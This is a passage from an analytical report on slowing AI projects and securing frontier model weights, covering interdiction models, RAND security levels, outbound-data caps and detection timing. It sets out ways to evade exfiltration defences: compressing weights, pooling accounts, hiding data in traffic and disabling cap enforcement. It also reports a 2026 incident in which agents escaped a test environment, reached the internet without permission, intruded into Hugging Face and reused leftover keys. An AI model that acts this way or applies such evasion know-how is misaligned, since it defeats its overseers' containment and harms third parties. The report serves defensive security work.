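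An example in Gutin's thesis shows why adapting helps. Two tasks run in parallel, and the project ends when both are complete. The first takes 40 units of time on average and the second takes 45. The defender can interdict only one task, which raises the average to 58 for the first or 60 for the second.

Without interdiction, the project takes 64 units on average. A defender who looked only at average durations would delay the second task, because 60 is the longest time available. The project would then take 76 units on average. Delaying the first task gives 78. The best plan is to wait until one task finishes and then delay the other, which gives 80. A defender who commits early may happen to delay the task that would have finished last anyway, but waiting removes the risk of using the interdiction on a task that turns out not to affect when the project finishes.

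Gutin also compared several strategies on a network of five tasks. With two interdictions, the best adaptive strategy produced an average finish time of 162, and a fixed plan calculated from average durations produced 159. With three interdictions, the adaptive strategy reached 184, but the fixed plan fell to 150 because the defender used all three on the path that would be longest if every task took its average time. Delaying whatever was in progress did better than the fixed plan, at 167.

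Much of the benefit may come from updating the plan, even roughly. In a random network of 20 tasks, the best adaptive strategy did only 3.1% better on average than a fixed plan that the defender recalculated after each event.

A defender can wait only if its measures take effect quickly. A developer can suspend a suspicious customer's account at short notice, but it can't rebuild a data centre once a thief is close to the weights. The assumption about durations also makes waiting look better than it is, because in Gutin's example an interdiction is as effective against a task that has been under way for months as against one that has just begun. A real thief who has copied most of a file would lose much less from a late repair to the defences.

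Gutin and colleagues extend their model to interdictions with uncertain results and to opponents who can speed up their tasks. Both extensions would be needed for AI, where a defender often can't tell whether a security measure has slowed anyone down.

### Delays with a common cause

So far, each interdiction has delayed one task. But a shortage of chips can slow a company's experiments, training runs and service to customers at once. *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2026) models this by sorting tasks that depend on the same supplier, team or platform into delay groups. The interdictor attacks whole groups.

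Their example project has eight tasks in three groups and takes 13 units of time if nothing goes wrong. Disrupting any one group extends it to 15. Disrupting the most damaging pair extends it to 18, so two disruptions that each add 2 units alone add 5 together. The two groups contain tasks on the same path, which becomes critical only when both groups are late.

A defender who tests one shared dependency at a time would rank the three groups equally and miss this. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the worst combination is hard in general, even when no group has more than two tasks. Their approximate methods still did about as well as an exact solver on networks of 5,000 tasks, and took much less time.

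Their model is practical when nobody knows the rates, because it requires only a list of which tasks share a dependency and a plausible range for each delay. Wu and colleagues argue that managers of one-off projects can usually supply this, even when they cannot estimate probabilities. A government could supply the same information about an outsider's AI project, at least for visible dependencies such as chips or a cloud provider.

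However, they give the opponent no alternative technologies, so the project's manager has to complete every task and can't respond to a disruption by taking another route. Their method can identify the weak points of one route, such as training a model independently, but can't show whether the outsider would switch to an open-weight model.

### Where AI fits these models badly

The weapons study drew on decades of published material about how weapons projects work. Nobody has a comparable description of a frontier AI project, and one written today would soon be out of date because the tasks take less and less time.

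Suppose an outsider needs ten months to train a model on the chips it has, and a defender delays the start by eight months. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, and the outsider can get them, the training run will take only five months. It will finish at month 13 instead of month 10, so the eight-month delay sets the outsider back only three months. In Brown and colleagues' model, the setback would be the full eight months, because the time a task takes doesn't depend on when it starts.

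The opponent in their model also commits to a single technology. That makes sense when every duration is known, because a second attempt would cost money without finishing the project sooner. When durations are uncertain, starting several routes at once improves the chance that one of them finishes early. A state can try to steal a model while its companies distil another and train their own, so it never has to make the choice that the defender is supposed to discover.

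Tasks the opponent has already finished are another difficulty. Brown and colleagues describe a version of their model in which the defender can set back a project already under way, for instance by destroying a completed plant that the opponent must then rebuild. A developer cannot undo the copying of a file. It has a better chance of cutting off computing power, at least when the outsider rents it, because a cloud provider can close the account.

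Finally, their defender faces only one opponent, whereas a frontier developer faces many, and the best plan against one may be useless against another. In the month-7 example, delaying the chips by four months sets back a criminal group that has no chips by four months, but it doesn't delay a state that already has a data centre full of them.

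## Slowing the theft of model weights

A developer's spending affects theft more directly than it affects the other routes to a frontier model, because the developer decides who can reach its weights, from where, and how quickly data can leave its facilities. It has little influence over which chips a foreign state owns or which models its rivals publish. Most of the thief's tasks are done in sequence, so making any one of them take longer usually delays the whole theft, unless the thief can start at a later step.

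### Four stages of a theft

A thief has to reach the organisation, gain access to the weights, move them out, and run them elsewhere. The table lists the main kinds of measures that slow each stage. RAND recommends most of them at one or more of its security levels.

| Stage | Measures that add time | What they cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching the organisation | Prompt software updates, hardware keys for logging in, checks on suppliers, guarded premises | Staff time; at higher levels, locked-down computers and a ban on phones |
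| Gaining access to the weights | Few copies, few authorised people, restricted software interfaces, two-person approval | Slower research; some tools stop working |
| Moving the weights out | Caps on outbound data, isolated networks, searches for storage devices | Less capacity for serving customers and for training across several sites |
| Making them run | Encryption that only approved chips can undo | New hardware, and the risk of losing a key |

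Much of the burden of these security measures falls on researchers. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, which RAND notes would break the rules it proposes for SL3 and above. At SL4, sensitive machines would run only software that had passed a strict security review. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail this review because they depend on so much outside code.

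Developers normally have little influence over the last stage, but a technique called confidential computing could give them some. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a sealed part of the chip, which decrypts them only for approved code. A thief who copied the encrypted file would also need the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this technique, though in 2024 the versions available for AI chips were immature and offered no protection against physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on the host computer's main processor, and chip makers still don't claim that their chips withstand physical attacks.

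An employee who already works with the weights starts at the third stage, and so may a technician at a cloud company.

### RAND's map of attacks

The SL1 to SL5 scale comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Fifteen are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code (four), misusing logins (four), undermining the system that controls access (four) and bypassing it (three). The other 23 are seven kinds of physical intrusion, five attacks that work through people, five specific to AI, three through suppliers, and three that reach isolated networks or intercept signals. RAND counts distillation among the AI-specific attacks, although it doesn't copy the weights file.

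Many of these attacks are alternatives, so the quickest one available determines how long the theft takes. If a developer has excellent software security but careless guards, a thief can save time by getting past the guards. RAND warns that extra spending on one category of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another.

RAND then estimated how feasible each attack was for each of its five classes of attacker, from a lone amateur to a state operation with 1,000 people. It generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for the two state-level classes, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

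All these scores are expert judgements. Most of the experts commented on a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of the experts' opinions, not a calculated average. It also says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a developer that says it has reached SL3 is comparing its security with those lists and has not been certified.

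### From SL3 to SL5

SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of ordinary good practice, such as installing updates promptly, requiring strong logins, encrypting storage, and keeping weights on servers instead of laptops. SL2 should stop most professional opportunists, but it doesn't address insiders. The three higher levels restrict access much more severely.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it should stop | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
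| Where the weights sit | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate servers, with specialised hardware at every outside connection | A completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers |
| Data leaving | For staff who run their own code on the weights, under 1% of the weights' size a year, for example | For all connections together, 5% a year, for example, enforced by hardware | Very few outside connections of any kind |
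| People | Background checks; two people approve changes to sensitive code | Closer monitoring of staff; at least a day's wait before such changes take effect | Supervision of everyone who enters |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed. An operation with a one in five chance of getting through each independent layer would get through two layers once in 25 attempts, four once in 625, and eight once in about 390,000. Real defences won't be that good, because one corrupt administrator or compromised supplier may open several layers at once.

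Productivity falls most at the top two levels. At SL5, an engineer couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault in the service. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that most reduced productivity and collaboration.

### How long a cap holds a file

A limit on outbound data works because the weights file is so large. The time a thief needs to move it out is

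Days to copy = size of file / (c × daily cap)

where c is the factor by which the thief can shrink the file. A one-terabyte file is 1,000 gigabytes, so under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day it takes 100 days if the thief can't shrink it at all.

A thief can usually shrink the weights before copying them. RAND notes that models perform decently with only four bits per weight, so if the original uses 16 bits, c is 4 and the copy takes 25 days instead of 100. Many frontier models are also made up of specialised parts, and RAND warns that a fraction of the weights, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A thief who could use both savings would need about six days. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the real one. If it is ten times smaller, a cap of 10 gigabytes a day delays the thief by ten days, and the developer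 would have to lower the cap to one gigabyte a day to restore the 100-day delay.

A limit on each person's output gives less protection if an attacker controls several accounts. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is to allow each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or two months if the file could be shrunk tenfold. RAND's SL4 limit avoids this problem because it covers all connections together.

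RAND gives its percentages as examples and says that setting the SL4 threshold more accurately will take further research. It also warns that the approach could fail if much smaller models became dangerous. A 20-gigabyte model could be copied out under the cap in two days, even without compression.

Even a well-chosen cap may delay effective access by less than the time it adds to the copying. The thief described earlier had three months to spare while waiting for chips, so making the copying take 100 days longer would delay them by little more than a week. The extra time is more useful if somebody notices the copying before it finishes.

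### Why customers make a cap hard to set

A server that nobody outside needs to use can have a very low cap, but a commercial model's cap has to leave room for the answers it sends to customers all day.

If each token of an answer takes up about four bytes, 10 gigabytes a day is enough for about 29,000 tokens a second, or fewer than 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A service producing a million tokens a second would send out about 346 gigabytes of text a day. At that rate, an attacker could send out a one-terabyte file in three days.

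A developer with that much traffic has to rely on distinguishing stolen data from legitimate answers. A thief who could hide the file in 1% of the traffic would need 289 days to steal it, or 29 days if they shrank it tenfold. Thiergart and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring for hidden data and unusual traffic, and physically limiting bandwidth in case the monitoring fails.

RAND's SL4 limit is far stricter. For a terabyte of weights, it allows 5 per cent, or 50 gigabytes, a year, which is enough for about 400 tokens a second, or eight conversations at once. RAND allows a developer to keep several separately protected copies of the weights, each with its own limit. A thousand copies could together serve 400,000 tokens a second, but a thief who controlled them all could remove a terabyte in about a week.

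RAND's experts had a heated debate about such a cap. Some thought it could be extremely useful without hampering legitimate work much, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. Based on the arithmetic, the optimists are more likely to be right about a research cluster with few outside users, and the pessimists about a service with millions of customers.

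Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more of the work next to the weights so that less data has to leave. For example, the developer could summarise experimental results before sending them out, or remove the long working notes that a model produces before its final answer. These steps reduce outgoing data from research more than from customer use, since customers still have to receive the final answers.

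### What developers claim

The most detailed public claim comes from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published in May with the release of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's own policy, distinct from RAND's SL3. It combines protection against misuse by customers with protection against theft. The protection against theft is meant to keep the weights from non-state attackers, so Anthropic made no promise about a determined foreign intelligence service.

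Anthropic lists limits on outbound bandwidth, controls on how staff change its systems, restrictions on the software that employees' computers can run, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. It said the first version of these protections would almost certainly be imperfect. It adopted them for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them.

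Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that Anthropic had limited outbound bandwidth to prevent anyone from stealing the full weights. Anthropic's announcement, as quoted on the third-party website AI for Less Suffering, was more cautious. The company expected to reach limits low enough to make it very difficult for an intruder to remove the weights undetected. In May 2025, then, Anthropic was still working towards limits that would achieve this by themselves.

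Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that ASL-3 proved feasible and that the company has been improving the safeguards since May 2025, though this is Anthropic's assessment of its own work. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new policy drops a pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate, and that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its security targets may be as demanding as before, but missing one is now less likely to stop development of the next model.

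Anthropic also credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though the companies' security could still differ.

The best available comparison across companies is an estimate that Thiergart gave in May 2025, which she presented as her own impression and which is now well over a year old. She said that most frontier laboratories were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. If she was right, most laboratories were then at or below the level meant to protect against criminals and insiders, and none was close to stopping a state that made theft a priority.

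### What an SL5 data centre would look like

Thiergart jointly leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project of the Institute for Security and Technology that aims to make the top level possible for AI companies. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the institute, lists laboratory decision-makers, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders among the participants. *Securing AI from exfiltration* mentions that another organisation, Intelligence Security Lab, is developing highly secure clusters of AI chips.

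The Task Force published its first draft standard in March 2026. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, all work on the most sensitive models takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Machines that need direct access to the weights sit in smaller areas of this network, called weight enclaves. The enclaves run only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed, and a physical limit on bandwidth should make it impractical to remove the weights even if every other defence fails. The draft does not specify the limit.

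The draft excludes customer traffic by keeping customers off the network. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, a stage at which they expect a model's value to come increasingly from internal use. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether a laboratory at SL5 could keep running models for users at all. The draft allows internal use, but a company that also wanted to sell access to the same model would need a copy somewhere less secure.

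The enclaves would also make training harder, because each has to fit inside a single facility and larger amounts of data must be carried between them on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One speculative alternative is for the sites to train separately and exchange updates once a day by physical delivery.

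Staff would work in rooms built to standards based on those for American intelligence facilities, with no wireless devices, cameras or video calls. They wouldn't necessarily have to live near the data centre, because the draft allows remote offices, in San Francisco for instance, to join the network if they meet the same physical requirements. Thiergart said that moving a laboratory's engineers to the desert would be extremely hard.

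### How long SL5 might take

Thiergart said in May 2025 that the Task Force wanted to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. The March 2026 draft aims for 2028 or 2029. A laboratory should then be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, so one that decided at the end of 2028 might not have it until mid-2029.

These dates are goals set by people working to meet them, and outside suppliers could cause delays. Thiergart and colleagues say that security features in AI chips take years to develop, and that developers need to involve chip makers while the chips are still being designed. Buildings also take a long time, so a developer that discovers a model needs either one can't add it at short notice.

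SL5 protection could easily arrive after the first models that need it. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, the earliest date they hope SL5 will be available.

Researchers disagree about whether private companies can reach SL5 on their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that they can't, because only governments can provide secure locations, counterintelligence support and the necessary physical isolation. It adds that companies have too little commercial reason to pay for protection that largely benefits the country as a whole. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort. Thiergart and colleagues are trying to get as far as they can without one. Their draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open whether such a certificate means much compared with a government's.

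### Insiders

The risk from insiders is the clearest reason to limit how many people have access. For SL3, RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an output-limited system, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. These limits are also expert judgements, and some of the experts disagreed with them. One group insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

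Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief, independently of everyone else.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would help | Chance that at least two would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 100 to 20 reduces the danger from a single insider by more than two thirds. Requiring two people for every sensitive action reduces it much further, and the two measures work best together. The 1% figure is invented, and assuming independence favours the defender, since a recruiter who has won over one employee may get an introduction to another.

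Loyalty is a weaker defence than employers might hope, because an employee who would never knowingly help a foreign state may be tricked into it. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to work for anyone and adapt the story to what the employee already believes. Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs, but apparently not in most cases. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of removing data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

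Governments deal with this through security clearances. Thiergart considers the American process too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. She also thinks that strict government-style compartments, which stop staff from sharing information, would reduce productivity too much. Her group's draft instead has five tiers of vetting. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they must be accompanied by a second person. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can feasibly come to a clearance, and say it may still not be enough.

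Many of the same measures would slow an AI system that tried to copy itself out, since it would face the same cap as a human thief. Thiergart thinks strong containment would give people time to find something better, though she doesn't think any system could contain a superhuman AI indefinitely.

### Copies in other buildings

Every additional copy of the weights gives a thief another target. Suppose a developer has cut the theft rate at its own data centre to 0.05 a year, but a cloud partner holds a second copy with a rate of 0.3. If the risks are independent, the combined rate is 0.35 and the expected time to a theft is a little under three years. Halving the rate at the developer's own site would add less than three months, while removing the partner's copy instead would raise the expected time to 20 years.

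The developer may find it hard to do without its cloud partner, which may own the chips that serve the developer's customers. RAND's recommendations limit which cloud services the developer can buy. At SL3, the cloud company must not share the machines holding the weights with its other customers. At SL4, the developer's hardware needs at least its own room, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the other requirements either. Some customers also run a developer's model on their own premises, where security depends on the customer's guards and staff as well as the developer's software.

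Security also depends on the country where the weights are held. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret, and warns that organisations will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services are willing to use state power at home. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country. A cap on outbound data does little to stop someone who can carry away the machines, although encryption may still help.

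Better security can't undo an earlier theft, because the thief keeps the copy. If a developer trains a model in 2027, faces a theft rate of 0.3 a year, and reaches SL5 two years later, there is a 45% chance that somebody has stolen the weights by then. SL5 would still protect the developer's next model. For the stolen one, the developer can only hope that the thief lacks the key or the chips, or that the model is out of date before the thief can use it.

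## Detection and response: when added time counts

A cap that forces a thief to spend ten days copying the weights protects them only if the developer notices and stops the copying within that time. Engineers who guard nuclear material plan for the same problem, because a wall or a locked door only delays intruders until the guards arrive. Developers can use their methods to check whether the time a defence adds is useful.

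### The last useful detection point

*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method developed at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It was simple enough to run on a hand-held programmable calculator. The method estimates the probability of interruption, which *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the chance that the response force arrives before the intruders finish their task.

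The analyst lists the intruders' tasks in order, with the time each takes and the chance of detecting the intruders there. The analyst then adds up the times, starting from the last task, until the total covers the guards' response time. Snell and Bingham, in *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm*, call the point where this happens the critical detection point. It is the last point at which detection is useful, because guards alerted any later will arrive after the intruders have finished.

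If the detectors work independently, the chance of interruption is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

where each p is the chance that one detector raises the alarm, and k is the last detector that leaves the responders enough time. An alarm here means that somebody hears it. *EASI Model*, an appendix to a textbook on physical protection, counts both the chance of detection and the chance that the message reaches the response force.

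Suppose a thief needs 20 hours to steal a model's weights, and the developer's security team needs 8 hours to respond to an alarm. (These figures are invented.)

| Stage | Duration | Chance of an alarm as it starts | Time left at that moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking in | 4 hours | 0.3 | 20 hours |
| Reaching the weights | 6 hours | 0.5 | 16 hours |
| Copying them out | 10 hours | 0.8 | 10 hours |

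All three alarms leave the team at least 8 hours to respond. The thief gets away only by avoiding all three, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 7%. The team therefore interrupts the theft 93% of the time.

If the thief works four times faster, the whole theft takes 5 hours. Even an alarm in the first minute then comes too late, so the chance of interruption falls to zero, even with perfect detectors. If the team cuts its response time to 3 hours, the first two alarms become useful again and the chance rises to 65%. The third still doesn't help, because the copying now takes only 2.5 hours.

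An extra half-hour of copying would make the third alarm useful and bring the chance back to 93%. An extra half-hour of breaking in would achieve nothing, because it would come before that alarm and leave responders no more time after it. Added time counts only if it falls between an alarm and the end of the theft and gives responders time they lacked.

*Path Analysis*, a 2011 Sandia training exercise, describes a saboteur crossing a nuclear site to reach plutonium. Guards who need 146 seconds to respond have a 54% chance of interrupting the saboteur. The chance rises to 88% if they respond in 90 seconds, and to 99% if the site also adds two minutes of obstacles at the plutonium. With both changes, another sensor on the inner fence makes no visible difference.

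The formula above gives 78% for the first case in the exercise. The exercise's own figure is much lower because it allows for variation in the times, and the last useful alarm leaves the guards a margin of only 18 seconds, so they sometimes arrive too late. A developer whose response only just fits the time available should also expect to do worse than the formula suggests.

### Why a file is harder to protect than plutonium

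Snell and Bingham distinguish between a saboteur, whom guards must stop before the saboteur reaches the target, and a thief, whom guards have extra time to catch on the way out. When a thief steals weights over a network, the copying is the way out, and the developer can no longer stop the theft once a usable part of the file has arrived.

The time available to respond during copying varies widely. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can move a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes, or a quarter of it in just over 3. No team of people can investigate an alarm and act on it that quickly, so the alarm is useful only if it comes before the copying starts. With the ten-day cap, the same 8-hour response would succeed if the alarm came within the first nine and a half days.

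Snell and Bingham also assume that a safeguard intruders have destroyed or disabled on the way in gives no protection on the way out. For a model, the equivalent would be an attacker taking over the system that enforces the cap, which would shrink the ten days to minutes. This is a good reason to enforce the cap in hardware, as RAND proposes at SL4.

A developer could instead have a program cut the connection as soon as traffic looks suspicious, which reduces the response time to seconds. But false alarms would also cut legitimate connections. If the program checks each connection once a minute and makes a mistake once in 100,000 checks, a research cluster with one outside connection would lose it by mistake about every ten weeks, and a service with 100 connections would lose one or two a day.

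### Spending on prevention or on response

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask how a defender should divide its money between finding flaws before an attacker does and ending intrusions. As in the weapons-project study, the defender commits to a plan and the attacker then chooses the best reply. Both sides look for the same flaw in an AI system. The attack fails if the defender finds it first; otherwise, the attacker gets in and stays until the defender removes them and repairs the flaw.

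Expected compromise time = A / (A + m) × 1 / μ

Here A is the rate at which the attacker's search succeeds, m is the rate for the defender's search, and μ is the rate at which the defender ends an intrusion. The first fraction is the chance that the attacker wins the search, and 1/μ is the average length of an intrusion. The attacker's gain and the defender's loss both grow with that length. A fast response can therefore also deter an attacker, because breaking in is no longer worth the effort of the search. In the model, the attacker gives up once mμ is high enough.

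In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, m and μ both start at 1. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan leaves m unchanged and puts all the extra money into response, raising μ to 2.4. The expected compromise time is then 0.30 units, and the total cost, counting both spending and losses, is 4.10. If the defender can spend only on finding flaws, the plan with the lowest total cost has an expected compromise time of 0.79 units and a total cost of 6.57. Spending more would reduce the compromise time further, but would cost more than it saved.

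However, the attacker gets in almost as often under either plan. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, the chance is 73% with the spending on response and 79% with the spending on discovery. When attackers search this cheaply and persistently, looking harder for flaws rarely changes who finds one first, whereas a faster response shortens every successful intrusion. When attacks cost twice as much, the best plan includes some spending on both. All these figures use illustrative inputs that Majumdar and Chavan did not fit to data on real attacks.

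Another result in the paper suggests that prevention can be slow. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any particular one. To be 95% sure of having repaired them all, the defender may need about 990 rounds, or nearly three years of daily testing. This estimate assumes that every repair works and no later change undoes it.

The case for spending on response is weaker when the attacker wants to copy a file. A thief who finishes copying in the first hour has done all the damage by then, so removing them in the second hour doesn't reduce it. This differs from the model, in which an intrusion that lasts half as long does half the damage.

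The model can be adapted to theft by multiplying the chance of a break-in by e^(−μ × copying time), the chance that the break-in lasts long enough to finish the copy. One unit of time is the average stay before any extra spending, so if that stay is ten days, 0.01 units is about two and a half hours.

| Time needed to copy the file | Chance of theft, money spent on discovery | Chance of theft, money spent on response |
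| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 29% | 7% |
| 0.1 units | 72% | 57% |
| 0.01 units | 78% | 71% |

When copying is slow, spending on response cuts the chance of theft by about three quarters. When copying is fast, it makes little difference, and neither plan protects the weights. These figures also overstate the benefit of the response plan, because they keep the attacker's effort at the level Majumdar and Chavan calculated. A thief who expects to be gone within hours has less reason to be deterred by a quick response, and would probably search harder. A developer should therefore slow the copying before paying for faster responders, or do both together.

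### Two weeks' warning

The best-documented test of detection and response at an AI company is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The models ran as agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions by itself. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
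| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to a hacking test but do not stop the test |
| 5 July | A second alarm; OpenAI takes the compromised software offline and repairs it |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get past the controls again and reach the internet |
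| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alarm at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and begins containing them |

The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, leaving ample time for almost any response. The failure was in the decision that should have followed. Sandia's method includes the chances of detecting an intruder and of alerting the responders, but assumes that the responders will then act. If the security team in the 93% example acted on only half of its alarms, its chance of interrupting the theft would fall to 62%.

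Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An earlier response may not have prevented the break-in, though. OpenAI acted on 5 July, and three days later the agents escaped through a different flaw. Stopping the test on 27 June might only have brought the same repair forward by a week. A lasting pause in the hacking tests would have been more likely to work, but nobody had yet understood what the messages between the agents meant.

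The agents finished downloading four private code repositories from Hugging Face before OpenAI knew about the theft. OpenAI's containment a week after the download could not recover them.

### How much faster is an AI intruder?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that gathered credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. OpenAI says its agents gained administrator-level access to one of these groups and a privileged foothold in another. A security team that left a Saturday alarm until Monday would have missed most of that spread. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this did not reliably happen before.

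Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or two to three a minute, day and night. This rate reflects activity more than speed, because many agents were working at once. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an AI research institute, found that about 700 agents took part over six days. Nobody knows how long a skilled human team would have needed for the same intrusion, so the incident can't confirm the example's fourfold speed-up or any other estimate of the speed-up.

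Using many agents can shorten a stage even if each agent is no quicker than a person. Suppose one agent takes ten hours on average to get through a stage, with the same chance of success at every moment. Twenty agents working independently would have their first success in half an hour on average. They would also be more likely to set off an alarm. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where the alarm of 5 July followed a crash that the agents caused by overloading the software. A large group of agents may be easier to notice than a single careful intruder, but it leaves defenders less time to respond.

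In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) concluded from the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks that models are getting better at sustaining long, complicated intrusions. A defender's timing depends on how quickly a model finishes rather than how long it can keep going. But a model that can complete every stage without help doesn't pause, as a human attacker would, to sleep or hand work to a colleague. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models also hacked real systems during testing.

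SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents used familiar methods, and that only their speed and independence were new. If so, familiar defences should still work, provided they don't depend on the intruder being slow. One such defence is a cap on outbound data, which limits how quickly any intruder can copy the file out. Suppose AI speeds up the first two stages of the invented theft fourfold, but a cap keeps the copying at ten hours. The theft then takes 12.5 hours, each of the three alarms still leaves at least 8 hours before the theft is complete, and the chance of interruption stays at 93%.

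RAND's proposed day-long wait before changes to sensitive code take effect has the same advantage, as do the short-lived credentials that SANS recommends. An intruder using a password that expires after an hour loses access even if nobody has noticed them, unless they can get a new one.

### What makes a response slow

Responding to an attack includes working out what happened, and AI can shorten that too. Hugging Face used AI models to go through its log of more than 17,000 events and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

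Shutting everything down can take longer than working out what happened. OpenAI began containing its agents within about a day of the alarm on 19 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

An incomplete clean-up also gives the next intruder a head start. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys left over from the earlier intrusion and used them to regain administrator access. In the invented theft, a thief who inherited access to the weights in this way would begin at the third stage and face only one alarm, which would reduce the chance of interruption from 93% to 80%. If that thief also copied the file four times faster, the chance would be zero, even with a three-hour response.

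## Getting the capability without the weights file

Output caps, isolated networks and alarms protect the weights file, but many outsiders can get the capability they want without it. They can use the model through somebody else's account, train a copy on its answers, learn how the developer made it, download a rival developer's model, or develop their own.

| Route | What the actor obtains | What it still lacks | What slows it | Who controls that |
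| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resold or stolen access | Immediate use of the real model | The file, privacy, and any guarantee that access will last | Identity checks and account closures | The developer, cloud companies and resellers |
| Distillation | An approximate copy of chosen skills | Its own base model and chips; any skill it did not copy | Fewer fraudulent accounts; answers that are less useful for training | The developer, with help from cloud companies and other laboratories |
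| Leaked research knowledge | A method that can improve every later model | Chips, data and engineers | Keeping projects apart, vetting staff, trade-secret law | The developer and the courts |
| A published rival model | A complete weights file, lawfully | Chips, and any skill that model lacks | A later release | The publisher, and perhaps its government |
| Independent development | A model and the capacity to train more | Often chips, and always time | Scarce chips; other developers' secrecy | Mainly governments and chip makers |

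### Using somebody else's account

An actor that only wants to use a frontier model can buy access from someone who has an account, or steal a login. The actor then gets the real model instead of an approximate copy, and needs no chips of its own because the model runs on the developer's. But it has to work around the developer's safety filters, it leaves a record of its requests, and it loses access if the developer closes the account.

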